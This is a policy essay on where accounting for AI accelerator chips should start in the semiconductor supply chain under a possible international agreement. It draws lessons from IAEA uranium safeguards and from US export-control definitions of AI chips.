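# Where Accounting for AI Chips Should Begin in the Semiconductor Supply Chain

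## How an AI accelerator is made, and what it means to account for one

An AI accelerator, usually called an AI chip, is a processor package for training or running AI models, such as an NVIDIA GPU or a Google TPU. If governments agreed to keep accounts of these chips, roughly as they already do for uranium and plutonium, their negotiators would have to decide at which stage of production a chip is first recorded. This is difficult because there is no single moment when a chip comes into existence. It begins as a pattern on a silicon disc in one factory, is combined with memory from another, and becomes a working machine in a third, often half a year later and sometimes in a different country. Anything that leaves this chain before the chosen stage would never be recorded, so nobody inspecting the records later would see that it was missing.

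Governments that agreed to limit AI development, say to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, would want a way to detect cheating. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. They would locate the chips at some initial point, by inspection or by monitoring the factories, and keep them under observation from then on.

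### Keeping the books

Accounting for chips means keeping ordinary stock records and having an outsider check them. For example, a company declares 100 chips on 1 January. Over the next three months it receives 40 more and ships 30, so its books show 110 on 31 March. An inspector then counts the chips in stock and finds 107. Nuclear accountants call this gap of three *material unaccounted for*, which the European Nuclear Society defines as the difference between the real inventory and the stock in the account books.

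The gap alone does not show what went wrong. Someone may have stolen three chips, mistyped a delivery note, or thrown out three failed chips without recording it. But the inspector can now ask the company about the gap and knows which three months to ask about. Chips are also easier to count than uranium powder because they come in whole units, and if the maker gives each one a serial number, the inspector can tell which three are missing.

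Inspectors can also check one site's records against another's. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an international registry to which chip plants would report production volumes, technical specifications and sales. Inspectors would compare the entries with factory output logs, customs and shipping papers, and large cloud companies' purchase and deployment data. For the 30 chips that left the warehouse in the example above, another site should have a record of receiving 30.

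Suppose the factory in the example had made 120 chips, but 20 were secretly removed before the stage at which the agreement requires an entry, so the January list showed only 100. The company's books can still balance, because 100 plus 40 less 30 is 110, the number on the shelf. The starting point, the stage at which full accountancy first applies, therefore determines whether inspectors have a record of those 20 chips. Under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) rules, that stage for uranium comes well after mining, when the material is pure enough for enrichment or for making fuel.

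### From a design to a working machine

A chip begins as a set of computer files, so there is nothing physical to count at the design stage. The industry calls companies that only design chips "fabless" and companies that only manufacture them "foundries" (Semiconductor Industry Association, *Making Semiconductors*, 2018). NVIDIA is fabless, and its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names outside suppliers for wafers, memory and assembly. Google and Amazon also design their own accelerators, with help from firms such as Broadcom and Marvell, and have other companies manufacture them.

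A foundry then prints many copies of the design onto a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip production from company accounts and analysts' reports, estimates that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC has about 90% of the world's most advanced capacity. NVIDIA also buys wafers from Samsung. TSMC's plants are mostly in Taiwan, though its Arizona site finished its first wafer of Blackwell, a recent generation of NVIDIA chips, in 2025. AI chips use only about a tenth of advanced wafers, but roughly nine-tenths of the supply of the special memory they need. The circuits on a finished wafer are complete, but TweakTown's *NVIDIA to send Arizona Blackwell chips back to Taiwan for final assembly* explains that wafers must still go through packaging before they yield functional chips.

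Technicians then test each copy electrically and saw the wafer into separate pieces, called logic dies. A wafer yields dozens of usable accelerator dies. In the methodology for its dataset on chip components, Epoch AI gives a typical pass rate of 50 to 85% at advanced nodes, with larger dies failing more often. A good logic die holds all the arithmetic circuits of an accelerator (or half of them, in Blackwell's case), but it can't compute anything outside a test rig because it lacks main memory and a package to bring in power and data.

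The memory comes from different factories. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a stack of memory dies, and three companies make nearly all of it: SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Vertical connections run through the dies to carry power and signals to the layers above. These connections take up room, which is one reason HBM dies are bigger than their ordinary equivalents, according to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. *Five Fun HBM Facts*, from the industry newsletter mkwsemiconductors, says that the memory company or its contractor stacks, packages and tests the HBM as a unit before anyone joins it to a processor, although some diagrams show the stacking as part of the later packaging step. A stack can therefore leave its factory as a finished product ready for sale, though it only stores data.

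In the newest generation, HBM4, memory makers are using foundry processes for the base die beneath each stack, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2025). SK hynix reportedly relies on TSMC's 12-nanometre process and Samsung on its own 4-nanometre one. The industry often calls this base die a "logic die" too, so a rule that used the phrase without defining it would cover part of the memory as well as the processor.

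Advanced packaging joins the logic and memory dies. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC's process, which dominates the market, is called CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. SemiWiki's *CoWoS® (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate)* outlines the steps. The packager makes an interposer, a thin layer of silicon full of fine wiring, and bonds the dies onto it side by side. The packager then mounts the assembly on a substrate that will connect it to a circuit board, encapsulates it and tests it. A Blackwell accelerator of the B200 type contains two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks.

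In late 2025 all of TSMC's CoWoS plants were in Taiwan, so the Blackwell dies made in Arizona had to cross the Pacific for packaging, the trade outlet I-Connect007 reported. Amkor, an American company that packages and tests dies made elsewhere (known in the industry as an OSAT), was building a plant in Arizona with TSMC, probably to open in 2027 or 2028. By Epoch AI's figures, the mature version of CoWoS succeeds 95 to 99% of the time, and each failure also scraps the attached logic and memory. A package that passes the final test is the first product in the chain that can compute, though it still needs power and a host computer.

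Contract manufacturers then mount the accelerators on boards, put the boards into servers and the servers into racks. One large NVIDIA Blackwell system holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors. NVIDIA lists Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet among the manufacturers it uses. For its newer Vera Rubin racks, it counts 25 factory sites in Taiwan alone, with Quanta, Pegatron and Inventec among the partners. NVIDIA says component manufacturing and final assembly are concentrated in China, Hong Kong, Israel, Korea and Taiwan, and it is expanding into the United States and Latin America. It sells whole racks, subsystems and single modules, and its direct customers include server makers, system integrators and distributors as well as the companies that will run the machines. Thousands of accelerators can work as one computer only once they are in a data centre with power, cooling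 and a network.

The unit of account changes along the supply chain. One hundred B200 accelerators require 200 logic dies and 800 HBM stacks, not counting scrap, and would fill one 72-GPU system with 28 left over. The word "wafer" also has two meanings. Logic dies are cut from one kind of wafer, but analysts also measure CoWoS capacity in wafers per month, and those are the wafers used in packaging.

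### How long each step takes

The figures below come from Epoch AI and two trade sites, EMSNow for logic wafers and TweakTown for memory. TweakTown was reporting TrendForce's numbers from 2024.

| Step | Usual time | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafer, start to finish | About 12 weeks on average; up to 14–20 for advanced processes | EMSNow |
| Wafer test and dicing | 1–4 weeks | Epoch AI |
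| HBM, from wafer start to final packaging | More than 6 months | TweakTown |
| CoWoS packaging, final assembly and test | About 8 weeks | Epoch AI |

ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, gives four to eight weeks for assembly and test of chips in general, so CoWoS is at the slow end. The memory may well be the oldest part of a finished accelerator. Epoch AI's lags end when the accelerator ships, so they exclude the time a contract manufacturer needs to build a server or rack.

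Epoch AI has published two lags for the logic die that differ because they count back from the accelerator's shipment to different points. Its analysis of how much of the world's component supply each chip designer used in 2025 gives a lag of about 16 weeks, counting back to fabrication. Its components methodology gives about 10 weeks, counting back only to the completed wafer, because that estimate has to line up with TSMC's revenue from wafers it has already shipped. Neither lag goes back to the start of fabrication, since a wafer that spends 14 to 20 weeks in the foundry and comes out 10 weeks before the accelerator ships must have gone in 24 to 30 weeks before shipment.

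A treaty drafter has to specify exactly when a die enters the books. If the text said only "on fabrication", two honest parties could disagree about the date by six weeks. Epoch AI estimates the volume of Amazon's Trainium2 accelerator at 335,000 units in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, six weeks amounts to about 155,000 chips.

Components can also wait a long time between steps. In January 2026 NVIDIA's balance sheet showed $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of work in process and $8.8 billion of finished goods, all valued at production cost and covering its other products as well as accelerators. Epoch AI assumes that HBM makes up about half of the accelerator share of the raw materials, that work in process is a mixture of bare logic dies and half-finished packages, and that finished goods are complete accelerators. It also assumes that 70% of the work in process had already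 reached packaging, though it used 50% in its analysis of designers' shares. Both figures are guesses because companies don't publish the breakdown, and an inspector could not rely on company accounts to count the dies in storage. Stocks of finished accelerators can also be large. Reuters reported that NVIDIA held around 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025. An agreement that took effect that winter would have needed an opening count of every such stock downstream of the point where its accounting began.

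### Diversion and undeclared production

People can get a chip past an accounting system through diversion or undeclared production, which nuclear inspectors treat as separate problems. Diversion involves items that have already been declared. VCDNP (2022), the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, defines it as the use of nuclear material covered by a peaceful-use commitment for a purpose that the agreement prohibits, in practice weapons. The IAEA adds removal "for purposes unknown", so that inspectors need not prove what became of the material. Chips have no equivalent treaty listing forbidden purposes, so their diversion is better defined more broadly, as the movement of a declared chip to an undeclared place, owner or use. Undeclared production is manufacture at a site, or in quantities, that the accounting body was never told about.

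A simple count revealed that three chips were missing from the warehouse and might have been diverted, but a count would not reveal undeclared production. If a packaging plant runs extra shifts and makes 20 accelerators beyond its declared output, every declared chip is still in place and the records balance. The IAEA treats undeclared production at a declared site as a separate thing to detect, and inspectors with access to the plant have a fair chance of noticing it. Twenty extra B200s need at least 40 logic dies and 160 HBM stacks, and they occupy the packaging line for weeks. An inspector with records of what went into the plant could see that it had taken in more components than its declared output required.

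An undeclared plant is a harder problem because no inspector visits it and it keeps no books for anyone to check. The IAEA's third objective for nuclear material covers undeclared material and activities anywhere in the state, and meeting it requires evidence from outside the accounts. For chips, Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes would probably work, and they include claims about chip production among the things such programmes could check.

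The starting point also affects which of these problems inspectors face. Suppose a foundry sends a crate of logic dies to an unlisted packaging plant. If accountancy begins at the wafer, the dies have already been recorded, so the foundry's count comes up short and inspectors have a case of diversion with a known date and quantity. If accountancy begins at packaging, the dies were never recorded. The breach is then undeclared production at the unlisted plant, which inspectors have to find without a shortfall in any count to alert them.

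## How nuclear safeguards chose their starting point, and later moved it

Uranium, like a chip, passes through a chain of plants before anyone can make fuel or a bomb from it. Miners dig up ore, or dissolve the uranium underground and pump it out. A mill or concentration plant extracts the uranium and packs it into 205-litre steel drums as uranium ore concentrate, or yellowcake, a coarse powder. A conversion plant dissolves the powder, removes impurities and makes either an oxide for fuel or uranium hexafluoride, which turns to gas when heated. An enrichment plant uses that gas to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that a uranium bomb needs, above the 0.7% found in nature.

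In the early 1970s the IAEA and its member states had to decide where along this chain accounting would begin. They set the starting point in paragraphs 33 and 34 of INFCIRC/153, the model text for a comprehensive safeguards agreement, by which a state places all its peaceful nuclear material under inspection. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the text.

### What paragraphs 33 and 34 require

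Paragraph 33 excludes material in mining and ore processing from safeguards. Paragraph 112 supports this by defining "source material", the legal term that covers natural uranium, as not including ore or the residue left after processing.

Concentrate is no longer ore, so the exclusion for ore doesn't clearly cover it once it has left the mill. But most concentrate isn't yet pure enough for the full rules to apply. Paragraphs 34(a) and 34(b) set lighter rules for this material, but they make sense only after reading 34(c).

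Paragraph 34(c) requires full accountancy for nuclear material "of a composition and purity suitable for fuel fabrication" or for enrichment, starting when the material leaves "the plant or the process stage" that produced it. Imports of such material, or of material from a later stage of the fuel cycle, are covered on arrival, so a country can't avoid these requirements by buying purified uranium abroad. From then on, the state must record every change in stock, report regularly to the IAEA and admit inspectors to check its records and reports.

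The words "or the process stage" proved important because they allowed accountancy to start inside a plant. Suppose a plant purifies uranium in one vessel and converts it to hexafluoride in another. If accountancy starts when material leaves the plant, the first entry is made at the loading dock. If it starts when material leaves the process stage, the first entry is made at the pipe between the two vessels, and everything downstream of that pipe is accounted for. The drafters allowed both, and the IAEA later made use of the choice.

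Uranium that hasn't reached the 34(c) standard is called "pre-34(c)" material, and a state reports it only when it crosses a border. Under 34(a), an exporter tells the IAEA the quantity, composition and destination of any such material it sends, directly or indirectly, to a state without nuclear weapons. Under 34(b), an importer reports the quantity and composition. Neither has to report material traded for specifically non-nuclear purposes. The two clauses don't cover stocks that stay in the country or exports to states with nuclear weapons, and they set no deadline for reporting.

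The rules are much stricter once material has passed the starting point. A state must then give advance notice of any export larger than one "effective kilogram", normally at least two weeks before packing. The effective kilogram weights material by its usefulness for weapons. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram, and a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% counts as 0.81 (the weight times the square of the enrichment). Natural uranium counts at one ten-thousandth of its weight, so ten tonnes make one effective kilogram.

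Ten tonnes is also the most natural uranium that a state can ask the IAEA to exempt from safeguards under paragraph 37. The IAEA uses the same figure as its "significant quantity" for natural uranium, which is roughly the amount at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out.

### Why uranium enters the books so late

The IAEA's INFCIRC/153 does not explain its choice of starting point, but paragraph 6 comes close. It tells inspectors to concentrate on the stages that involve material "from which nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices could readily be made", and to minimize checks on everything else.

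Yellowcake is far from being such material, and a stolen drum of it would have no direct use in a weapon. *Implementing Safeguards-by-Design at Natural Uranium Conversion Plants* (Loden and Begovich, 2012), a guide for the US Department of Energy, notes that yellowcake's impurities must be removed before it can go into fuel. A bomb maker would then need either an enrichment plant or a reactor plus a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium. Ten tonnes of natural uranium contains about 70 kilograms of uranium-235, mixed with more than a hundred times as much uranium-238.

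Even past the starting point, inspectors apply fairly light safeguards to natural uranium. According to Loden and Begovich, the goal at a conversion plant is a 50% chance of detecting the loss of ten tonnes within a year.

Another good reason to start late is that uranium is hard to measure at the mine. McGinnis (2013), in *Overview of Process Monitoring Related to the Production of Uranium Ore Concentrate*, a report for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, explains that the uranium content of ore varies so much that nobody knows accurately how much goes into a mill. Without that figure, the mill can't draw up an accurate balance. Some uranium also stays behind in large, hard-to-reach equipment, and the process chemicals limit the accuracy of the instruments. According to McGinnis, national regulators don't require companies to close a uranium balance at the mine.

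Money was another factor. Under paragraph 4, safeguards should avoid hampering a state's economic development or interfering unduly with its nuclear industry, and paragraph 6 adds that they should be cost-effective. McGinnis counts 17 countries with capacity to produce concentrate in 2009, worth about $8 billion a year at the price of the time. Those countries had an obvious interest in keeping inspectors out of their mines, which would also save the IAEA the cost of the visits.

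So the late start was a reasonable bet, but it assumed that inspectors would know about every plant able to purify yellowcake. If they do, a hidden stock is of little use to its owner until it enters a plant they inspect.

Loden and Begovich identify a way around this that doesn't need a secret plant. The operator of a conversion plant could feed in undeclared concentrate and take out undeclared product, which is their main concern at such plants alongside the diversion of declared material. Suppose a plant reports 100 tonnes of uranium in its feed but processes 110. It can secretly ship out ten tonnes of pure product, one significant quantity, and its books will still balance. This is the same problem as the 20 unrecorded chips in the earlier factory example. Inspectors address it by watching the plant itself. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Uranium Conversion Plants*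 (2017) recommends as few entry and exit points as possible, visible pipework, and seals and cameras where workers fill drums and cylinders.

A conversion plant that nobody has declared defeats all of these measures.

### How the line moved

For about thirty years the IAEA read paragraph 34(c) as referring to the output of conversion plants, usually uranium hexafluoride. According to a 2015 account by the Stimson Center, an American research institute, that reading changed in 2003. An internal IAEA document, Policy Paper 18, moved the starting point upstream to purified uranyl nitrate, the liquid that conversion plants produce when they dissolve concentrate and clean it. The liquid met the purity test and left a process stage, even if it didn't leave the plant. The new reading applied to states without nuclear weapons that had both a comprehensive agreement and the Additional Protocol, a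 later, voluntary supplement to that agreement.

The effect was clearest at Cameco's refinery in Blind River, Ontario, which IAEA safeguards had never covered. Under the new policy, accountancy began when workers added drums of uranium concentrate (yellowcake) to the production line. The tens of thousands of drums stored at the same site stayed outside the accounts as pre-34(c) material. Yellowcake could therefore become subject to accountancy within hours of leaving storage, without any change in its composition.

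Accounting can start before uranium meets the legal purity test, but not after. The IAEA's 2017 guidance gives a practical reason for starting earlier. Uranium often meets the test just after solvent extraction, the cleaning step, but at that point it is a solution moving through pipes, and measuring it there may be impractical or too expensive. In such cases, accounting starts further upstream, for example where concentrate enters the process in drums that can be weighed.

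Bringing one refinery into the system created a steady stream of work. CNSC (2021), the Canadian nuclear regulator, lists what the IAEA did at Blind River from 2012 to 2020:

- 7 verifications of the physical inventory
- 24 checks that the plant matched its declared design
- 24 random inspections at short notice
- 1 visit under the Additional Protocol

The regulator evaluated the stock-taking on two further occasions, when the IAEA did not verify the inventory. The measurement problems also remained. The IAEA installed standard weights in 2019 so that the refinery could check its scales, and the regulator used three-dimensional laser scans to determine how much uranium some of the process vessels held.

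The IAEA went further upstream in Policy Paper 21, published in December 2013 (Mei, Lockwood and LaMontagne, 2015, *Implications of IAEA Policy Paper 21 for the Nuclear Industry*). It clarified that some concentrates, and some uranium solutions from before the product stage of a conversion plant, already have the composition and purity described in paragraph 34(c). Those materials need full accountancy and regular access for inspectors, even if they are in drums at a mill.

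The treaty text had not changed, but according to Stimson, processing had improved so much that some suppliers were advertising their yellowcake as pure enough for fuel fabrication. If that is true, a customer could skip the conversion plant, where inspectors expected to find the uranium. Stimson also says that several proliferators had exploited the weak controls on ore and yellowcake, and that mining was spreading to countries with little or no nuclear regulation.

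Mei and colleagues, who worked for the US Department of Energy and its laboratories, expected that countries whose mills make sufficiently pure concentrate would need laws and procedures for reporting on it. They also expected that the IAEA would have to decide how much of its limited budget and staff to spend on mills. Stimson named Australia, Canada and Kazakhstan among the affected suppliers and predicted that a number of member states would contest the IAEA's policy paper. The IAEA held that policy papers are internal documents, which it may introduce and apply on its own authority.

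In March 2015, Stimson still described Policy Paper 21 as under consideration, more than a year after the publication date that Mei and colleagues give. The American officials' date is more specific and probably better, but the confusion suggests that publishing the paper did not settle the matter. The best evidence of its later effect is the IAEA's 2017 guidance, which says that yellowcake and concentrate "often are not" subject to full safeguards. The IAEA determines where a plant's material becomes pure enough for full safeguards, and discusses this with the national authority. Policy Paper 21 therefore gave the IAEA grounds to bring particular products from particular plants into the accounts, but not yellowcake as a whole.

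A fair objection to moving the starting point by reinterpretation is that a government may sign its agreement when "suitable for fuel fabrication" means the output of a conversion plant, and later find inspectors at its mills without ever having voted for that. But changing the rules formally is very slow. Each state has its own agreement with the IAEA, and both parties must consent to any amendment. Even when the IAEA's Board adds a substance to the list of nuclear materials, paragraph 112 makes the addition binding on a state only once that state accepts it. Without reinterpretation, the starting point would probably still be where it was in 1972, even though the industry's product has grown steadily purer.

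### Lighter reporting from mines and mills

The IAEA also found a way to learn about uranium that had not yet reached the starting point, without accounting for it. In the early 1990s it discovered undeclared material and activities in some states that had comprehensive agreements, which showed that checking declared plants was not enough. It responded with a programme to test whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997.

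Article 2.a(v) of the protocol requires the state to declare where each mine and concentration plant is, whether it is operating and how much it could produce in a year. The state also declares actual annual production for the whole country, and for an individual mine if the IAEA asks.

Under Article 2.a(vi), a state declares the quantity, chemical composition and intended use, nuclear or not, of the pre-34(c) uranium at each location that holds more than ten tonnes of it. For locations holding between one and ten tonnes, the state declares only a national total, and only if that total exceeds ten tonnes. A country with nine tonnes in one warehouse and none elsewhere would not have to declare it. The article also covers exports and imports of more than ten tonnes a year for non-nuclear purposes, which paragraphs 34(a) and 34(b) had left out.

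Both articles state that the information does not require detailed nuclear material accountancy. A state updates this information once a year, by 15 May, for the previous calendar year. A stock moved on 1 January might therefore not appear in a declaration for more than sixteen months.

The protocol bars the IAEA from checking these declarations "mechanistically or systematically", but inspectors may visit selected locations, usually with 24 hours' notice, to make sure that nothing undeclared is there. They may count items, take samples and read the records. For some other kinds of location, a state that can't provide access may offer the IAEA another way to get the information it needs, but the protocol has no such alternative for declared mines and uranium stores.

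The resulting system has three levels of strictness:

| | Pre-34(c) uranium, safeguards agreement only | Pre-34(c) uranium, with Additional Protocol | Uranium that meets 34(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock inside the country | No report | Yearly declaration for sites above 10 tonnes | Full records and regular reports |
| Export for nuclear use | Report if the buyer is a state without nuclear weapons | Same | Advance notice above 10 tonnes of natural uranium |
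| Inspectors | No routine role | Selective access | Routine inspections |

The measures in the middle column take little effort and give the IAEA a rough figure to compare with the amounts conversion plants report receiving, but they can't replace accountancy. McGinnis points out that the IAEA can use satellite images to judge whether a mine is working, but lacks the people and technical means to verify all of a state's uranium that has not yet reached the starting point.

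### Concentrate outside the accounts

Some yellowcake lawfully moves outside the IAEA's required reporting. McGinnis gives the example of Brazil, which has exported ammonium diuranate, a form of yellowcake, to France. The material was not pure enough for 34(c), and 34(a) covers only exports to states without nuclear weapons, so it did not apply to France. Brazil's safeguards agreement therefore did not oblige it to report the shipments, and any reporting was voluntary or a matter of contract between the companies. The Additional Protocol would not require a report either, because its export clause for such material covers only non-nuclear purposes. An inspector trying to add up the world's yellowcake would see production in one country and have no required export report to explain where it went.

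Companies usually know much more than the IAEA does. According to McGinnis, concentrate stored at US mines that leach uranium underground entered the national accounting database only when it left for a conversion plant, unless a foreign government had attached conditions to it. Yet American producers had to tell their regulator about a sudden loss of 15 pounds, and Australian producers had to report the loss of a single sample. Six of the seven largest producers said they could already detect the loss of one drum, or about half a tonne. The rule leaves this information uncollected, although much of it already exists.

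McGinnis worries less about someone stealing a single drum than about managers or engineers who produce more than they declare, store the surplus and sell it to a state with a secret weapons programme. He thinks they could hide this from their own company and government where oversight is poor. A count would find nothing missing because the surplus was never declared, and the same would be true of chips packaged during a plant's unreported extra shifts.

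Some drums did go missing in Libya. The country gave up a secret nuclear weapons programme in 2003 but kept a stock of yellowcake. In March 2023 the IAEA told its member states that ten drums, containing about 2.5 tonnes of natural uranium as concentrate, were missing from their declared site, which was in an area the government did not control. Within days, forces in eastern Libya said they had found the drums near the border with Chad. The immediate danger was small, because the amount was a quarter of a significant quantity and the uranium still needed purifying and enriching. Inspectors could state the loss exactly because they had a declaration to count against, but they could not tell from it when the drums had left.

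The quantities in Niger were far larger. In June 2025 its military government nationalised Somaïr, a uranium mine that the French company Orano had operated. In late November a truck convoy took uranium concentrate from the mine, reportedly about 1,000 tonnes, and Orano said it had not organised the shipment. That is between 85 and 100 significant quantities, depending on whether the figure refers to the powder or to the uranium in it. None of this was secret, and much of the dispute was about who owned the uranium. But moving pre-34(c) material within a country requires no entry in any IAEA account. Under 34(a), Niger would have to report an export to a state without nuclear weapons, but not one to a nuclear-weapon state such as Russia or China.

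After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, looters reached uranium that had been under IAEA safeguards. The IAEA reported that its inspectors returned in June, two months after the looting, and verified that the amount that may have been dispersed was not a proliferation concern. Inspectors can reach this kind of conclusion only if they have an earlier inventory to compare against.

Governments have sometimes controlled concentrate by other means when they were worried about a particular buyer. McGinnis cites United Nations Security Council resolutions 1696 and 1737, which called on states to prohibit sales of concentrate to Iran. Banning sales to one country was much easier than starting to count every drum in the world, but such a ban depends on governments already agreeing which buyer is a threat.

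### What carries over from the uranium rule

The most useful feature of paragraph 34(c) is that it defines the starting point by what the material is fit for, not by a list of products. The same sentence could therefore cover hexafluoride in 1972, uranyl nitrate in 2003 and some yellowcake in 2013. A list that named hexafluoride would have needed an amendment each time or gone out of date. The drawback is that people can disagree about fitness. Somebody has to decide whether a particular powder is pure enough, and the producer has a strong incentive to say that it isn't. A drafter who borrows this kind of test, for chips or anything else, should also have the inspecting body make the determination and discuss it with the state.

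Light reporting before the starting point is also worth copying, but with fewer gaps. The exemption for exports to nuclear-weapon states made some sense for uranium, because those states already had the bomb and nobody was trying to detect whether they would build one. Such an exemption would undermine an agreement meant to restrain the leading powers themselves. Yearly reporting suits a material that is many steps from being dangerous, but it would work much less well for a product that is a few weeks from use.

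The IAEA showed that the starting point can be moved, but also that moving it through internal papers invites disputes over authority. It would be better for an AI chip agreement to include the power to revise the starting point from the beginning, and to specify who may use that power and how much notice they must give. The Blind River refinery offers some guidance on how much notice is reasonable, since inspectors were still installing weights to check its scales sixteen years after the policy changed.

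## Deciding what counts as an AI chip and what a starting point must achieve

Before drafters can decide where accounting begins, they have to define "AI chip" in terms that someone at a factory can check. A laboratory can test whether a uranium sample meets the 34(c) standard, but chips have no equivalent test. AI accelerators do much the same arithmetic as the graphics chips in gaming computers, and foundries can make both with the same equipment.

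In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a full draft treaty that defines AI chips by purpose, covering circuits designed primarily for AI computations and any other hardware that could effectively be repurposed for them. They leave the precise wording to an annex and concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Their draft therefore regulates clusters, requiring any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 NVIDIA H100s to be in a monitored facility, whatever the seller calls the chips.

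That could work in a data centre, where an inspector can add up the machines. It is little help to a packaging plant, which has to decide whether to record a chip without knowing whether it will end up alone in a workstation or beside ten thousand others. Accounting therefore needs a definition that can be applied to each item individually.

### Four ways to define the chip

US export controls contain the most detailed attempts to define an AI chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) uses computing performance, transistor count, the presence of HBM and whether the chip is marketed for data centres as criteria.

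Performance is the main criterion. The rule calculates a chip's "total processing performance", or TPP, from multiply-accumulate operations, the basic step of AI arithmetic:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bits per input

The 2 is there because each operation counts as one multiplication and one addition. If a chip can work at several levels of precision, the highest result applies. An H100 performs 989 trillion additions and multiplications per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824, which is above the threshold of 4,800.

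A smaller chip is also covered if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density" is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic dies in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and a 250 mm² die has a density of 8 and is covered. With a 500 mm² die, its density would be 4, which would put it in a less restricted category. The density test makes it harder to escape the controls by selling a lot of computing power as several small chips.

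Performance is close to what governments care about, but it is hard to check early in production. An official can apply the formula at any stage using the highest figure the manufacturer claims, though this doesn't verify the claim. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a foundry may struggle to work out performance from a design file, and its contract with the customer may forbid it to try. The formula also adds up the performance of every processing unit in the finished chip. Each of the two logic dies in a B200 provides about half the total, so an inspector can't calculate the legal figure from one bare die.

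Once the chip is in its package, outsiders can test it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened a route for exporting chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China. One condition is that an independent American laboratory test a sample of its choosing from every shipment. To qualify, chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, explains that this bandwidth is the total between the processor and its memory chips, so nobody can measure it before the two are connected. The H100 and H200 use the same logic die but carry 80 and 141 gigabytes of memory, so an inspector with only the die couldn't tell which product it would become.

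Transistor count is easier to apply to a bare die. The US method multiplies the die's area by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre. If a process fits 100 million, a 300 mm² die has at most 30 billion transistors. The true number may be much lower, and in borderline cases the company can estimate it from the design file. A foundry knows its process and the size of its dies, so an inspector could check this calculation on site.

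However, the relevant transistor count is again the total for the finished package (the US rule for foundries starts at 30 billion), so the foundry needs to learn from the packager how many dies the package will contain. A high transistor count also doesn't show that a chip is meant for AI. By the makers' own figures, Apple's M3 Max laptop processor has 92 billion transistors, more than the H100's 80 billion. The Bureau of Industry and Security also found that some chips below its earlier warning level of 50 billion transistors could exceed the performance threshold.

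HBM is easier to recognise. It is on the packager's parts list, and an inspector can see the stacks before the lid goes on. A bare logic die shows at most the connections for HBM, so a definition based on HBM only becomes useful at packaging. It also misses accelerators built without HBM.

The memory itself can be defined earlier. The US rule covers HBM with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the stack or its package, whether or not it follows the industry standard. Epoch AI uses 11 by 11 millimetres as the standard size of a stack, which would put the threshold at 242 gigabytes per second. Once a packager joins the stack to a logic die in a product that mainly does processing, the stack no longer counts as memory under the rule. A treaty that counted both HBM and accelerators would need a similar clause to avoid counting the same stack twice.

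Marketing is the weakest of the four. In the US rule, it mainly serves to exempt consumer products. A chip that was neither designed nor marketed for data centres is outside these controls if its TPP is below 4,800. Inspectors can apply this test at any stage because they only have to read the marketing material, but the seller writes that material. A government making chips for its own secret AI programme wouldn't need to market them.

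| Definition | What a bare die shows | What a finished package shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing performance | Only the designer's claim | A figure that a laboratory can test | Hard to verify before packaging |
| Transistor count | An upper estimate for that die | The total for all its dies | Includes large chips that aren't for AI |
| Presence of HBM | At most, connections for it | The stacks themselves | Misses accelerators without HBM |
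| Data-centre marketing | Nothing physical | Nothing physical | The seller controls it |

A drafter can choose more than one. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, a foundry or packaging company that wants to export an advanced logic chip must presume that it is a restricted data-centre chip. The presumption no longer applies if a designer accepted by the government attests that the chip's performance is lower, or if a trusted packager confirms that its transistor count is low enough. The agency adopted this approach because customers who want to evade the controls may lie about what their chips can do.

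A treaty could work in a similar way. It would define an AI chip by performance, and treat any sufficiently large die from an advanced process as an AI chip until someone showed otherwise. This would create some paperwork for makers of laptop and phone processors. But without that presumption, an inspector at a foundry would have to accept the customer's description of every die.

The thresholds will also need revising. The United States set its first ones in October 2022, learned that chips outside them were nearly as good for training AI models, and tightened the rule a year later. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security added further controls on advanced computing in November 2026. Scher and colleagues would let a technical body propose changes to the treaty's technical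 definitions, with the United States and China each able to veto them. It would be sensible to include the thresholds in those definitions, though either country could then block an update that affected its own chips.

### What would "pure enough" mean for a chip?

Under paragraph 34(c), uranium only has to be fit for the next major process, not ready for use in a bomb. The closest equivalent for chips is a logic die that has passed its electrical test, which is fit for packaging but still needs difficult work before it can compute.

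A rule based on this comparison might start accounting "when a logic die suitable for use in an AI accelerator passes its wafer test". The parties would then not have to record the 15 to 50% of dies that typically fail. But inspectors would have to monitor the scrapped dies, because a dishonest foundry could mark good dies as failures and remove them. Nobody can measure the finished product's performance at this point, so deciding whether a die is "suitable" would require a presumption like the American one.

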